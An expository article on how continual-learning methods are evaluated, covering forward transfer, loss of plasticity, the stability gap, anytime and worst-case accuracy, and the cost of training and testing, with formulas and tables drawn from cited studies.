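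Wołczyk and colleagues designed their benchmark around forward transfer because they think the field has concentrated too much on forgetting. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pushing an object behind a wall, for a million time steps each, and then repeats the sequence. To find out how much transfer to expect, they trained a network on one task, fine-tuned it on another, and repeated this for every pair. Few pairs had negative transfer. If a learner got as much help on each task as the best single earlier task could give, its average forward transfer over the sequence would be 0.46. They add that a learner could do better by combining knowledge from several tasks.

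Many of the seven methods Wołczyk and colleagues tested handled forgetting fairly well but reduced forward transfer, where they struggled to beat simple baselines. The researchers attribute this to methods protecting old tasks by limiting how much the network can change, which also restricts later learning. Other design choices can also affect transfer. In their matrix of task pairs, transfer from some tasks to themselves was small, mainly because the learning algorithm emptied its store of recent experience between tasks.

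Learning Curve Area (LCA) is a related measure without the comparison to a new network. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced it for learners that see each training example only once. They test a network after every small batch and average its accuracy over the tasks, so that Z with subscript b is the average accuracy on a task after b batches of training on it. Then

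$$\mathrm{LCA}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta} Z_b$$

If each round in the example were one batch, LCA over the first batch (β = 1) would be 40 per cent for the continual learner and 25 per cent for the new network. Over all four batches, it would be 67.4 per cent and 58 per cent, respectively. The paper recommends a small β to distinguish fast learners from slow ones that reach the same final accuracy. Since LCA has no baseline, a high value may only mean that the tasks are easy. LCA is useful for comparing methods on the same tasks, but it can't show whether any of them benefited from earlier learning.

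### Losing the ability to learn

Over a long sequence of tasks, a network can gradually become worse at learning anything new. Forgetting scores do not measure this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then took a test on 200 others. It never had to return to an earlier pair, so forgetting played no part in its scores. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well.

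On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was about the same as or lower than that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened at every learning rate shown. Dohare and colleagues also found severe drops across many network designs and training algorithms.

They ran a second experiment on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the earlier classes in the training data. At each stage they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was better at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Continual training on all the classes so far is one of the two forms of joint training used as an upper baseline, so loss of plasticity can lower that baseline as well as the accuracy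 of the methods compared with it.

The worst failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot was trained to walk. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, and the standard algorithm adapted less well each time. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed on every attempt.

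In the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive or duplicated one another, and the weights had often grown large. Keeping the weights small helped, but continual backpropagation worked best. This method restarts a tiny fraction of the least-used units with random weights during training. On CIFAR-100, it replaced roughly one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity.

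Average forgetting can even improve as a network loses plasticity, because tasks learned less well have less accuracy to lose. In a two-way task, where guessing scores 50 per cent, a task learned to 88 per cent can lose 38 points before it reaches chance, but one learned to 75 per cent can lose only 25. Learning accuracy shows the decline, but it should be plotted task by task, since averaging over the whole sequence mixes good early results with poor late ones. The sequence also has to be long. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a ten-task benchmark can easily miss it.

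It is less certain how much this matters outside such experiments. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most studies switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, while the world tends to change gradually. In one of their tests, a network memorised random labels for the MNIST images, and each task had a new set of labels. Its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they faded each set of labels into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed near perfect. They conclude that existing benchmarks may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. The loss also depends on the type of task. When the tasks used shuffled pixels instead of random labels, test accuracy fell by only about 10 per cent over 100 abrupt changes.

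But abrupt change cannot be the whole explanation, because the walking robot also failed on an unchanging floor. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in language models. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, recorded how fast its error fell, and discarded the copy. Because the test language was always the same, the results could be compared even if the eight languages differed in difficulty.

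At first, learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese. Eventually all the models began to learn it more slowly, the smallest after a single cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after seven. Three small models trained on an unchanging mixture of the eight languages also declined in the end. The effects were small, on the order of a few per cent or less in the larger models, and differences between languages often hid them when the researchers tested more often. The onset roughly followed a power law:

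$$K \approx 0.000013\,N^{0.827}$$

Here K is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins, and N is the number of model parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling N therefore multiplies the amount of training before the decline by about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the study.

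The prediction fits an earlier result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). After the same kind of instruction training, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But Springer and colleagues attribute this to weights that have become more sensitive to any change. A sensitive model may do worse because new training damages what it already knew, even if it can still learn, so the result only indirectly supports a loss of plasticity.

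Network design can also affect plasticity loss. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, showed no loss of plasticity with replay and improved as it trained on more tasks. Two older types of network failed to learn at all with the same replay. The tasks were simple, and the paper offers only a conjecture about the cause. The evidence for plasticity loss is strongest for small networks trained on long sequences of abruptly changing tasks. Studies in that setting also risk the largest error if they leave out learning accuracy.

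### Comparing forgetting at equal learning

A comparison that reports both learning and forgetting can still be unfair. A model changes less when training stops early or uses a low learning rate, so it will usually learn less and forget less. If one method shows 5 points of forgetting and another shows 10, the reason may be that the first was stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this by comparing methods at the same level of performance on the new task. They asked whether a language model forgets more under supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate supplied answers, or under reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, separately on mathematics, science questions and using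 software tools. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings. They tested every version on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

Each version is a point on a graph of new-task accuracy against accuracy on the old benchmarks. The versions that no other version beats on both form the Pareto frontier, a curve of the method's best trade-offs. Comparing the two methods' curves at the same new-task accuracy keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky choice of settings.

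With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy, but the model lost much of its earlier ability. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss. In science and tool use, the supervised models kept some of their old ability at modest levels of new-task accuracy but declined quickly as they approached the highest levels, so comparing the methods only at a modest level would have understated the difference. Repeating the supervised science experiment with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off.

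Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the best predictor of forgetting across both methods was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, calculated on prompts from the new task. KL divergence measures how much the models' output probabilities differ. A curve based on it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. In the image experiment, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even the Fisher-weighted distance, which EWC penalises, accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation.

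The image experiment also suggests why the two methods differ. A network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. In one version of supervised training, every even image was labelled 0 and every odd image 1, so the network had to give up other answers that were just as correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep its existing preferences. When the researchers chose correct labels as close as possible to the original network's predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from small changes in behaviour, not from reinforcement learning as such. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* reaches a similar theoretical conclusion in a simple linear model, where correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting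 if training also fits an arbitrary preference among correct answers.

KL divergence on the new task does not predict forgetting reliably enough to replace testing on the old tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence on an old task limits how far the reward on that task can fall, but there is no such guarantee for divergence on the new task. Calculating divergence on an old task requires prompts from that task, and a researcher who has them could usually test the model on it directly.

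The method of comparison is more widely useful than the predictor. To compare learners A and B, researchers would vary the training of each and measure forgetting where both had learned the tasks equally well. If no setting could bring B above 60 per cent, its zero forgetting could not show how it compares with A at 90. The drawback is that this takes many training runs. Also, with twenty tasks in sequence, two methods may learn equally well on average while one learns the early tasks better and the other the late ones.

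### Whether forgetting less helps with new tasks

Hammoud and colleagues found a link between retention and accuracy on near-future data. This gives defenders of forgetting as a metric a good reply to much of this argument, because a method that forgets less may also transfer more. Chaudhry and colleagues made this point in the A-GEM paper, describing forgetting as an indirect sign of how quickly a model may learn something new.

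Chen and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a conflict between retention and transfer because of the way they measured transfer. A method that protects old tasks restricts its own updates on the new task, so its accuracy after those updates depends both on how useful its existing features are and on how strongly it restricts changes to the network. To measure the usefulness of the features alone, they freeze the network after each task and train a temporary linear classifier on top of it, using k examples of each class in the next task, where k is typically between 5 and 20. The accuracy of this classifier is their measure of forward transfer. They then discard the classifier and begin normal training on the next task.

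They applied this test to several training methods on six image benchmarks, starting either from random weights or from a network already trained on ImageNet. In general, methods that forgot less had features that transferred better. The table gives the rank correlation between retention and transfer for three of the benchmarks, with the range over different values of k. A value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the methods in the same order.

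| Benchmark | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CLEAR, 100 classes | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks of 20 classes | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |

Of the 33 reported correlations, 26 are above 0.5. The weakest, 0.16, is not significantly different from zero. It comes from a version of CIFAR-100 in which each task contains one class from each of 20 broad categories, so the tasks are very similar.

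One method that broke the pattern trains a new classifier on frozen features before it updates the whole network. When it started from a pretrained model, it transferred best even though it forgot more of the sequence than some of the other methods. Chen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, the pretraining data, and found that it had kept more of that knowledge than the others. This supports their view that retention helps, but it also means that the usual forgetting score does not measure retention of the knowledge that mattered most for transfer, because it covers only tasks in the sequence.

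The correlation doesn't prove that retention causes transfer. The two methods that tended to forget least had access to all the earlier data at every step, so they trained on a wider range of images than naive fine-tuning did, and that alone could give them better features. A stricter test would hold the data constant and vary only how much the network retained. Methods that restrict changes to the weights, such as EWC, are also the most likely to behave like learner B, but the EWC results are in an appendix and not in the main comparison.

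Even a perfect correlation would not fully answer the objection. The temporary classifier shows how useful the network's features are without the continual learner's restrictions. A deployed system that keeps those restrictions may have excellent features and still learn the next task slowly. Chen and colleagues accept that accuracy after training is the useful measure for a learner working through a fixed sequence of tasks, but recommend their own measure for models that other people will later adapt to tasks not known in advance.

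## The case for measuring performance throughout training

ACC measures a model's accuracy at the end of the whole sequence. A company may deploy the model long before then and update it after each new task, so its customers use the model at every stage. Lesort's version of ACC covers those stages by averaging every entry on and below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. For learner A this average is 82.3, compared with 79 for the last row alone. It is higher because it includes accuracies measured before learner A had forgotten so much of tasks 1 and 2.

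This average gives later stages more weight because later rows have more entries. *Kaizen* (Tang, Qendro and colleagues, 2023) averages each row first and then averages the row averages, to measure models that are put into use before the last task. Learner A's rows average 90, 83.5 and 79, which gives 84.2. This is the better figure if the model is used for the same amount of time after each task.

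The three row averages, plotted in order, form a per-experience curve. Plotting a separate curve for each task, using the columns of the matrix, is more informative. Learner A's curve for task 1 runs 90, 75, 66, and its curve for task 2 runs 92, 78. A curve's starting height shows how well the network learned the task, and its slope shows how fast the network then lost accuracy on it.

Average accuracy can fall without any forgetting. A new task may be harder than the earlier ones, and in the class-incremental setting every new task adds more wrong answers to choose from. Plotting the accuracy of joint training at each stage on the same graph helps separate these effects from forgetting. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* uses cumulative accuracy instead. To track the first 20 classes, for example, it tests every later version of the network on those classes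 and restricts its answers to them, so the test stays equally hard.

### The worst class

An average over tasks can hide one that has failed completely, and an average within a task can hide a failed class in the same way. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, consider systems that inspect factory products, where a good average is little comfort if the system misses one kind of defect. They propose Minimal Incremental Class Accuracy (MICA):

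$$\mathrm{MICA}_i = \min_k r_{i,k}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the accuracy on class k after training on task i, where k runs over every class seen so far.

GDumb is a simple baseline that trains a network only on stored examples. On CIFAR-100, with 20 stored images per class, two strong methods had average accuracies of 67 and 61 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for GDumb. Yet as the number of tasks grew, the strong methods did about as badly as GDumb on the worst class.

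Konaté and colleagues also combine the MICA values from all stages into one score, which is less convincing. They multiply the mean of these values by one minus the difference between the highest and the lowest. Suppose one method's worst class scores 90, 10 and 10 per cent over three stages, and another's scores 10 per cent every time. The first method is never worse than the second, but its combined score is 7.3 per cent and the second's is 10 per cent. The plain MICA curve avoids this problem, although it is sensitive to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each class's score is noisy, and the lowest of 100 noisy scores will usually be lower than the true minimum.

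### The stability gap

Even a separate curve for each class has only one point per experience. Suppose a network scores 95 per cent on task 1 after learning it. During training on task 2, its accuracy on task 1 falls to 60 per cent and then recovers to 90. Tests at the end of each task would show a loss of 5 points and miss the 35-point drop faced by anyone who used the network at its low point.

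In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found that drops like this are common. When they tested networks after every training update, accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as a new task began, then partly or fully recovered. They named this pattern the stability gap, and they think it had gone unnoticed because researchers usually tested only at the end of a task.

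De Lange and colleagues used replay in most of their experiments. They divided MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100) and MiniImagenet (100 ImageNet classes) into groups of classes. In a fourth benchmark, Mini-DomainNet, the classes stay the same but the image style changes, for example from clip art to paintings. The gap appeared in all four benchmarks and in a test on spoken words. It also appeared with other methods, including EWC and Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with the accuracy matrix. De Lange and colleagues did not test methods that freeze the parts of a network used for old tasks, since accuracy on those tasks cannot change.

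They defined four measures for these curves. Minimum accuracy (min-ACC) takes the lowest score on each earlier task at any time since the network finished learning it, and averages these scores:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ \min_{t_j < n \le t} A_j(n)$$

In this formula, k is the current task, Aⱼ(n) is the accuracy on task j after update n, tⱼ is the update at which training on task j ended, and t is the current update. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) adds the current task:

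$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}A_k(t) + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}$$

If the network in the example ends with 92 per cent on task 2, its ACC is 91. Its min-ACC is 60, and its WC-ACC is (92 + 60)/2, or 76.

Windowed forgetting is the largest fall in accuracy within any w consecutive tests, averaged over tasks. Windowed plasticity is the largest rise. Neither requires known task boundaries, so both also work on streams without clear tasks. Suppose successive tests on task 1 during training on task 2 gave accuracies of 95, 78, 60, 72, 84 and 90%. With a window of three tests, the largest fall is 35 points and the largest rise is 24. With a window of two, they are 18 and 12. A paper therefore has to report both the window and the time between tests. Windowed plasticity can also include the recovery of old knowledge, as it does in this example.

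None of the four measures distinguishes a temporary loss from a permanent one. Naive fine-tuning also has a min-ACC of zero on the three class-incremental benchmarks, and it doesn't recover. Evaluations still need the final accuracy to show how much of the lost accuracy returned, which in the example is 30 of the 35 points.

### How far accuracy falls

With replay on MiniImagenet, ACC was 32.9 per cent and min-ACC was 0.5 per cent. Accuracy on each earlier task had fallen almost to zero at some point after the network learned it. On CIFAR-10, when the network saw each image only once, ACC was 41.8 per cent even though accuracy on every earlier task had fallen to zero at least once.

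De Lange and colleagues then tested less often to see how much of the drop they would miss. The table gives min-ACC, in per cent, for the same replay experiments.

| Benchmark | Test after every update | Every 10 updates | Every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | 73.0 | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| MiniImagenet, 20 tasks | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet, 4 tasks | 9.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 |

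On MNIST, testing every 100 updates missed most of the drop. On CIFAR-10, the average changed little, but in two of the five runs the sparser tests entirely missed a fall to zero on the fourth task.

The gap between ACC and min-ACC also grows when consecutive tasks are less alike. In one experiment, a network learned MNIST digits at three angles. When the rotation between tasks increased from 10 to 80 degrees, ACC fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell by 25.1, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. A benchmark with similar tasks may therefore reveal little about how far accuracy would drop after a sudden change.

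Ordinary forgetting scores are not a reliable substitute for measures taken throughout training. Their correlation with windowed forgetting was 0.86 on MNIST and 0.61 on MiniImagenet, but −0.37 on CIFAR-10.

### Why replay does not prevent the drop

It seems odd that accuracy on old tasks should collapse while the network is training on examples from them. De Lange and colleagues explain it by splitting the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights, into two parts:

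$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

The constant α sets the balance between the new task and the old ones. When a new task begins, the network has just finished minimising its error on the old data, so the old part of the gradient is close to zero. The new part is large and almost entirely determines the first updates, which damage performance on the old tasks. The old error then rises, its gradient grows, and the network relearns what it has lost. On this account, replay preserves old knowledge at least partly through this relearning.

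The same reasoning applies to EWC. The gradient of its penalty with respect to each weight is proportional to the weight's distance from its old value. That distance is zero at the first update, so the penalty doesn't affect that update.

GEM fits less well. It is designed to alter any update that would increase the error on stored examples, so it should reduce the gap. But its gap on MNIST was larger than that of ordinary replay, and De Lange and colleagues do not settle why.

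Limited memory does not cause the stability gap, which remained even when every past example was stored, making replay close to joint training. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reviews later work suggesting that the cause is the path training takes through the space of possible weights. In one CIFAR experiment, a straight path of low error led from the old weights to weights that worked well for all the data, but training with momentum left that path at every change of task.

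Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in agents that learned to balance a pole. Each new task scrambled the agent's measurements of the pole and cart in a different way. Although the agents kept practising every earlier task, each of the four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop on old tasks after at least one task change. Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after training on each new task. For two of the algorithms, these networks did about as well on task 1 as the networks at either end, although performance had dropped sharply during training. For the other two, performance also dipped along the straight line.

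If the first updates after a task change cause the damage, making them gentler should help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) reduced the temporary collapse in performance after a task change by training mostly on the old objective at first and gradually shifting to the new one. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues reduced the collapse by changing the update rule instead.

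### When people use the system as it learns

A temporary drop in performance can do harm when a system is used while it trains, as with a robot that learns on the job or a model that has to answer questions during training. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the incoming data could cause a sudden change on purpose to make the system fail for a while. A drop may harm nobody if a company trains a private copy of its model and customers keep the old version until training has finished, so not every method should be judged by its worst moment.

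For systems in constant use, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference*, proposed the area under the accuracy curve. They measure accuracy on everything learned so far at regular intervals, for example after every n training examples. With evenly spaced tests, the area comes down to an average, and *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) writes it that way:

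$$A_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l$$

L is the number of tests and aₗ is the accuracy at test l. If questions arrive at a steady rate and resemble the test questions, the area estimates the share that the system answers correctly over its whole period of use.

Two learners might both finish at 80 per cent. The first scores 40, 60, 70 and 80 in four evenly spaced tests. The second stores its data, trains only at the end, and scores 10, 10, 10 and 80. The area under the curve, which here is the mean of the four scores, is 62.5 per cent for the first learner and 27.5 per cent for the second.

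If a method is tested only at the end of the training sequence, it can gain an advantage by postponing its training. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) makes this objection to baselines that train offline and cannot make predictions during the sequence.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* treats the area and average anytime accuracy as the same measure, and shows how much this measure can change a comparison. The table gives results for two replay methods on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, in per cent. MIR replays the stored examples that the next update would harm most. SCR learns features that place images of the same class close together.

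| Method | Final accuracy | Average anytime accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 |

The methods had nearly equal final accuracy, but SCR was much more accurate and more stable during training. But on a second benchmark, Split-TinyImagenet, SCR did worse than MIR on all three measures.

WC-ACC also tends to be higher for accurate methods, since at the end of a task it cannot exceed ACC. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) therefore reports the gap between the two relative to average accuracy, which makes it fairer to compare the stability of strong and weak methods.

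A brief collapse hardly affects the area under the accuracy curve. If accuracy falls by 35 points for 20 updates out of 1,000, the area shrinks by only 0.7 points. This is acceptable if each error does little harm, but min-ACC is more useful when a single bad period could be dangerous.

### Drops during language-model training

*Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar dip in language models. The researchers trained OpenLlama-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average score on four sets of medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Meanwhile, the model became steadily better at predicting medical text, so a researcher who tracked only prediction error would have missed the drop.

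This differs from the original stability gap because the scores fell in the subject the model was being trained on. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge while temporarily losing its general ability to follow instructions, which it also needed to answer the questions. Its scores on common-sense tasks dipped and recovered in the same way, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Training repeatedly on a smaller, better selection of medical text, mixed with text like the original training data, raised the average medical score from 36.2 to 40.7 per cent with 40 per cent of the training budget. The dip mattered even though nobody was using the model, because recovery took up training time.

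More recent work has not settled the cause. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls the gap in continued pretraining "theoretically underexplained". *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a large jump in training loss in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Replay made the jump smaller, while higher learning rates made it larger. But higher learning rates also led to a lower final loss, so a method that removes the jump could produce a worse final model. The paper leaves open whether the jump itself does harm.

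A flat performance curve can also be misleading. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the information behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Frequent tests of the output would catch the loss of behaviour but could miss the later deterioration.

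### What frequent testing costs

The main practical objection to all this testing is the computation it requires, which can be estimated for De Lange and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The network made about 400 updates on each of five tasks. Each update used 256 new images and, after the first task, 256 stored ones. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so the whole training run took about as much as classifying 2.8 million images.

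Testing after every update, with 1,000 images for each task seen so far, means classifying 400 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) images, or 6 million. This takes about twice as much computation as the training. The ratio grows in longer sequences because each new task adds another test set. With twenty tasks of the same size, testing would take about seven times as much computation as training.

Using smaller test sets is one way to reduce computation. CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test images for each pair of classes, so using 1,000 halves the computation needed for each test. De Lange and colleagues found that 1,000 images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test sets, while 100 gave noisier ones. On MNIST, windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 20.8 points with all the test images, 21.2 with 1,000 and 27.8 with 100. Small samples exaggerate the drop because the measure uses the largest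 fall, including falls due to chance.

Researchers can also test most often when a drop is most likely. Pusch and colleagues tested their agents every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. In the CIFAR-10 example, testing after each of the first 50 updates on a task and then after every 50th would take 57 tests per task instead of 400. Testing would then use just under a third as much compute as training. This schedule requires knowing when the task changes. In a stream without clear boundaries, a sudden rise in the error on incoming data could trigger the extra tests.

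A second processor can test a saved copy of the model while training continues, as De Lange and colleagues suggest. This saves time but not computation.

The objection is often weaker for large language models. Suppose a test has 10,000 multiple-choice questions of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all. Each test token takes about a third as much computation as a training token, so one test adds about 0.03 per cent to the computation needed to train on 5 billion tokens. If their tests were this size, Guo and colleagues could have tested a hundred times as often with about 3 per cent more computation. Tests that require long written answers, or many steps of work by an agent, would take far more computation.

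## The case for measuring cost

Saving computation is one of the main reasons to learn continually. A company that has kept all its data can always use joint training, so a continual learner has to come close to the same accuracy with less computation.

The possible saving depends on how often the company needs an updated model. Suppose data arrive in T equal portions, and training on one portion costs one unit. Naive fine-tuning on each portion as it arrives costs T units in all. Retraining on all the data so far after every portion costs

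$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With ten portions, fine-tuning on each new portion takes 10 units in total, while retraining on all the data so far each time takes 55. But a company that needs a model only at the end can retrain once on all ten portions for 10 units, so fine-tuning saves it nothing.

Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* that a method is hard to justify if it uses more computation than joint training. Such a method needs another advantage. It may work where privacy rules require deleting old data or on a device that has no room to store them, or it may learn a new example in seconds when retraining would take days. Accuracy and forgetting scores cannot confirm these advantages, so a paper that relies on one also has to measure storage or update time.

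### How to measure resources

The simplest measure of training is the number of updates. Harun and colleagues count one update each time the network processes an example and computes how to change its weights, while many papers count one per batch. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, but some updates take far more computation than others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) adds that some training algorithms compute several steps ahead within a single step, which makes the number of steps almost meaningless.

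Counting arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, takes into account the work inside each update. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that FLOPs have no universal definition. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, others as two. The total also leaves out the time a processor spends fetching numbers from memory, and it doesn't show how many operations can run at once. A network that needs fewer operations can therefore run slower than one that needs more.

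Wall-clock time includes those delays, and the price of renting hardware is proportional to it. But times from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the processor, the software, the programmer's skill and which steps are timed. For example, *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) reports total run times that include testing after each experience, and frequent testing can take longer than training.

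One experiment with a language model shows how far these measures can diverge. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1.1-billion-parameter model to medical text. They used the Fisher information, which EWC also uses, to choose documents that would teach the model something new without disturbing its old abilities. Training on 1 billion chosen tokens gave better medical results and less forgetting than 10 billion tokens of ordinary replay.

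| Measure | Replay | Chosen documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (billions) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations (10¹⁸) | 62.1 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| GPU-hours | 271.4 | 69.3 | 3.9 |

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The advantage shrinks in the second row because the selection process examines many documents that it then rejects. It shrinks again in the third row because the processors worked less efficiently during selection than during training, probably from handling documents one at a time. GPU-hours come closest to what a user would pay.

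The number of parameters determines how much space a finished model needs, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the model does. A network can use the same weights in many layers, or use only a few of its weights for each input. Dehghani and colleagues compared three kinds of Transformer. One that shared weights across layers looked efficient when measured by parameters but not by operations, while one that used only some of its weights for each input showed the opposite pattern.

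Peak memory is the most working memory that training uses at any moment. If it exceeds the device's limit, the run stops, even if average use is low. Model size alone is not enough to predict the peak, because training must also hold intermediate results and the values needed to calculate each update to the model. Software can often lower the peak by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, but this slows training.

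Papers on replay usually report the number of stored examples. This count ignores the size of each example and may leave out new data waiting for training. Storage can also be very cheap. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) estimates that hard disks for the roughly 1.1 terabytes of ImageNet-21k cost about 50 times less than training a large vision Transformer on it once. A strict limit on stored images therefore saves a data centre very little money, though it may be essential on a small device.

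Energy is power multiplied by time, so reporting power alone can mislead. *ENCL* (2026), which tests continual learning for low-power, brain-inspired networks, reports that its method used 17 to 40 per cent less power than replay and, because training also took less time, 23 to 65 per cent less energy.

Software estimates of energy use can be inaccurate. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran 50 image and language models on one workstation and compared software estimates with readings from a meter at the wall socket. CodeCarbon, a popular tool that reads the power sensors of the main processors, consistently underestimated energy use, with errors of up to 40 per cent. It misses components such as the power supply. Fischer tested models only while they answered requests, so the error during training may differ.

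Reports of energy use should also specify which steps they count. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) includes the search for good training settings in its training energy, and separately measures the energy used to detect changes in the data. Most comparisons of continual learning methods count only the final training run. Converting energy into carbon emissions is another difficulty, because the result depends on the local electricity supply and can change from hour to hour.

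### Some methods cost more than joint training

Harun and colleagues compared the resources that several methods used to learn the 1,000 image classes in ImageNet-1K. The classes arrived in ten groups of 100. All the methods used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, or an enlarged version of it. The table gives some of the results. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

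| Method | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Updates (millions) | Parameters (millions) | Memory and storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, once | 89.08 | 115.31 | 11.68 | 192.89 |
| DER without pruning | 82.86 | 213.17 | 116.89 | 22.74 |
| WA | 81.10 | 133.23 | 11.68 | 22.32 |
| REMIND | 79.43 | 58.78 | 11.68 | 2.05 |
| iCaRL | 44.00 | 79.94 | 11.68 | 22.32 |

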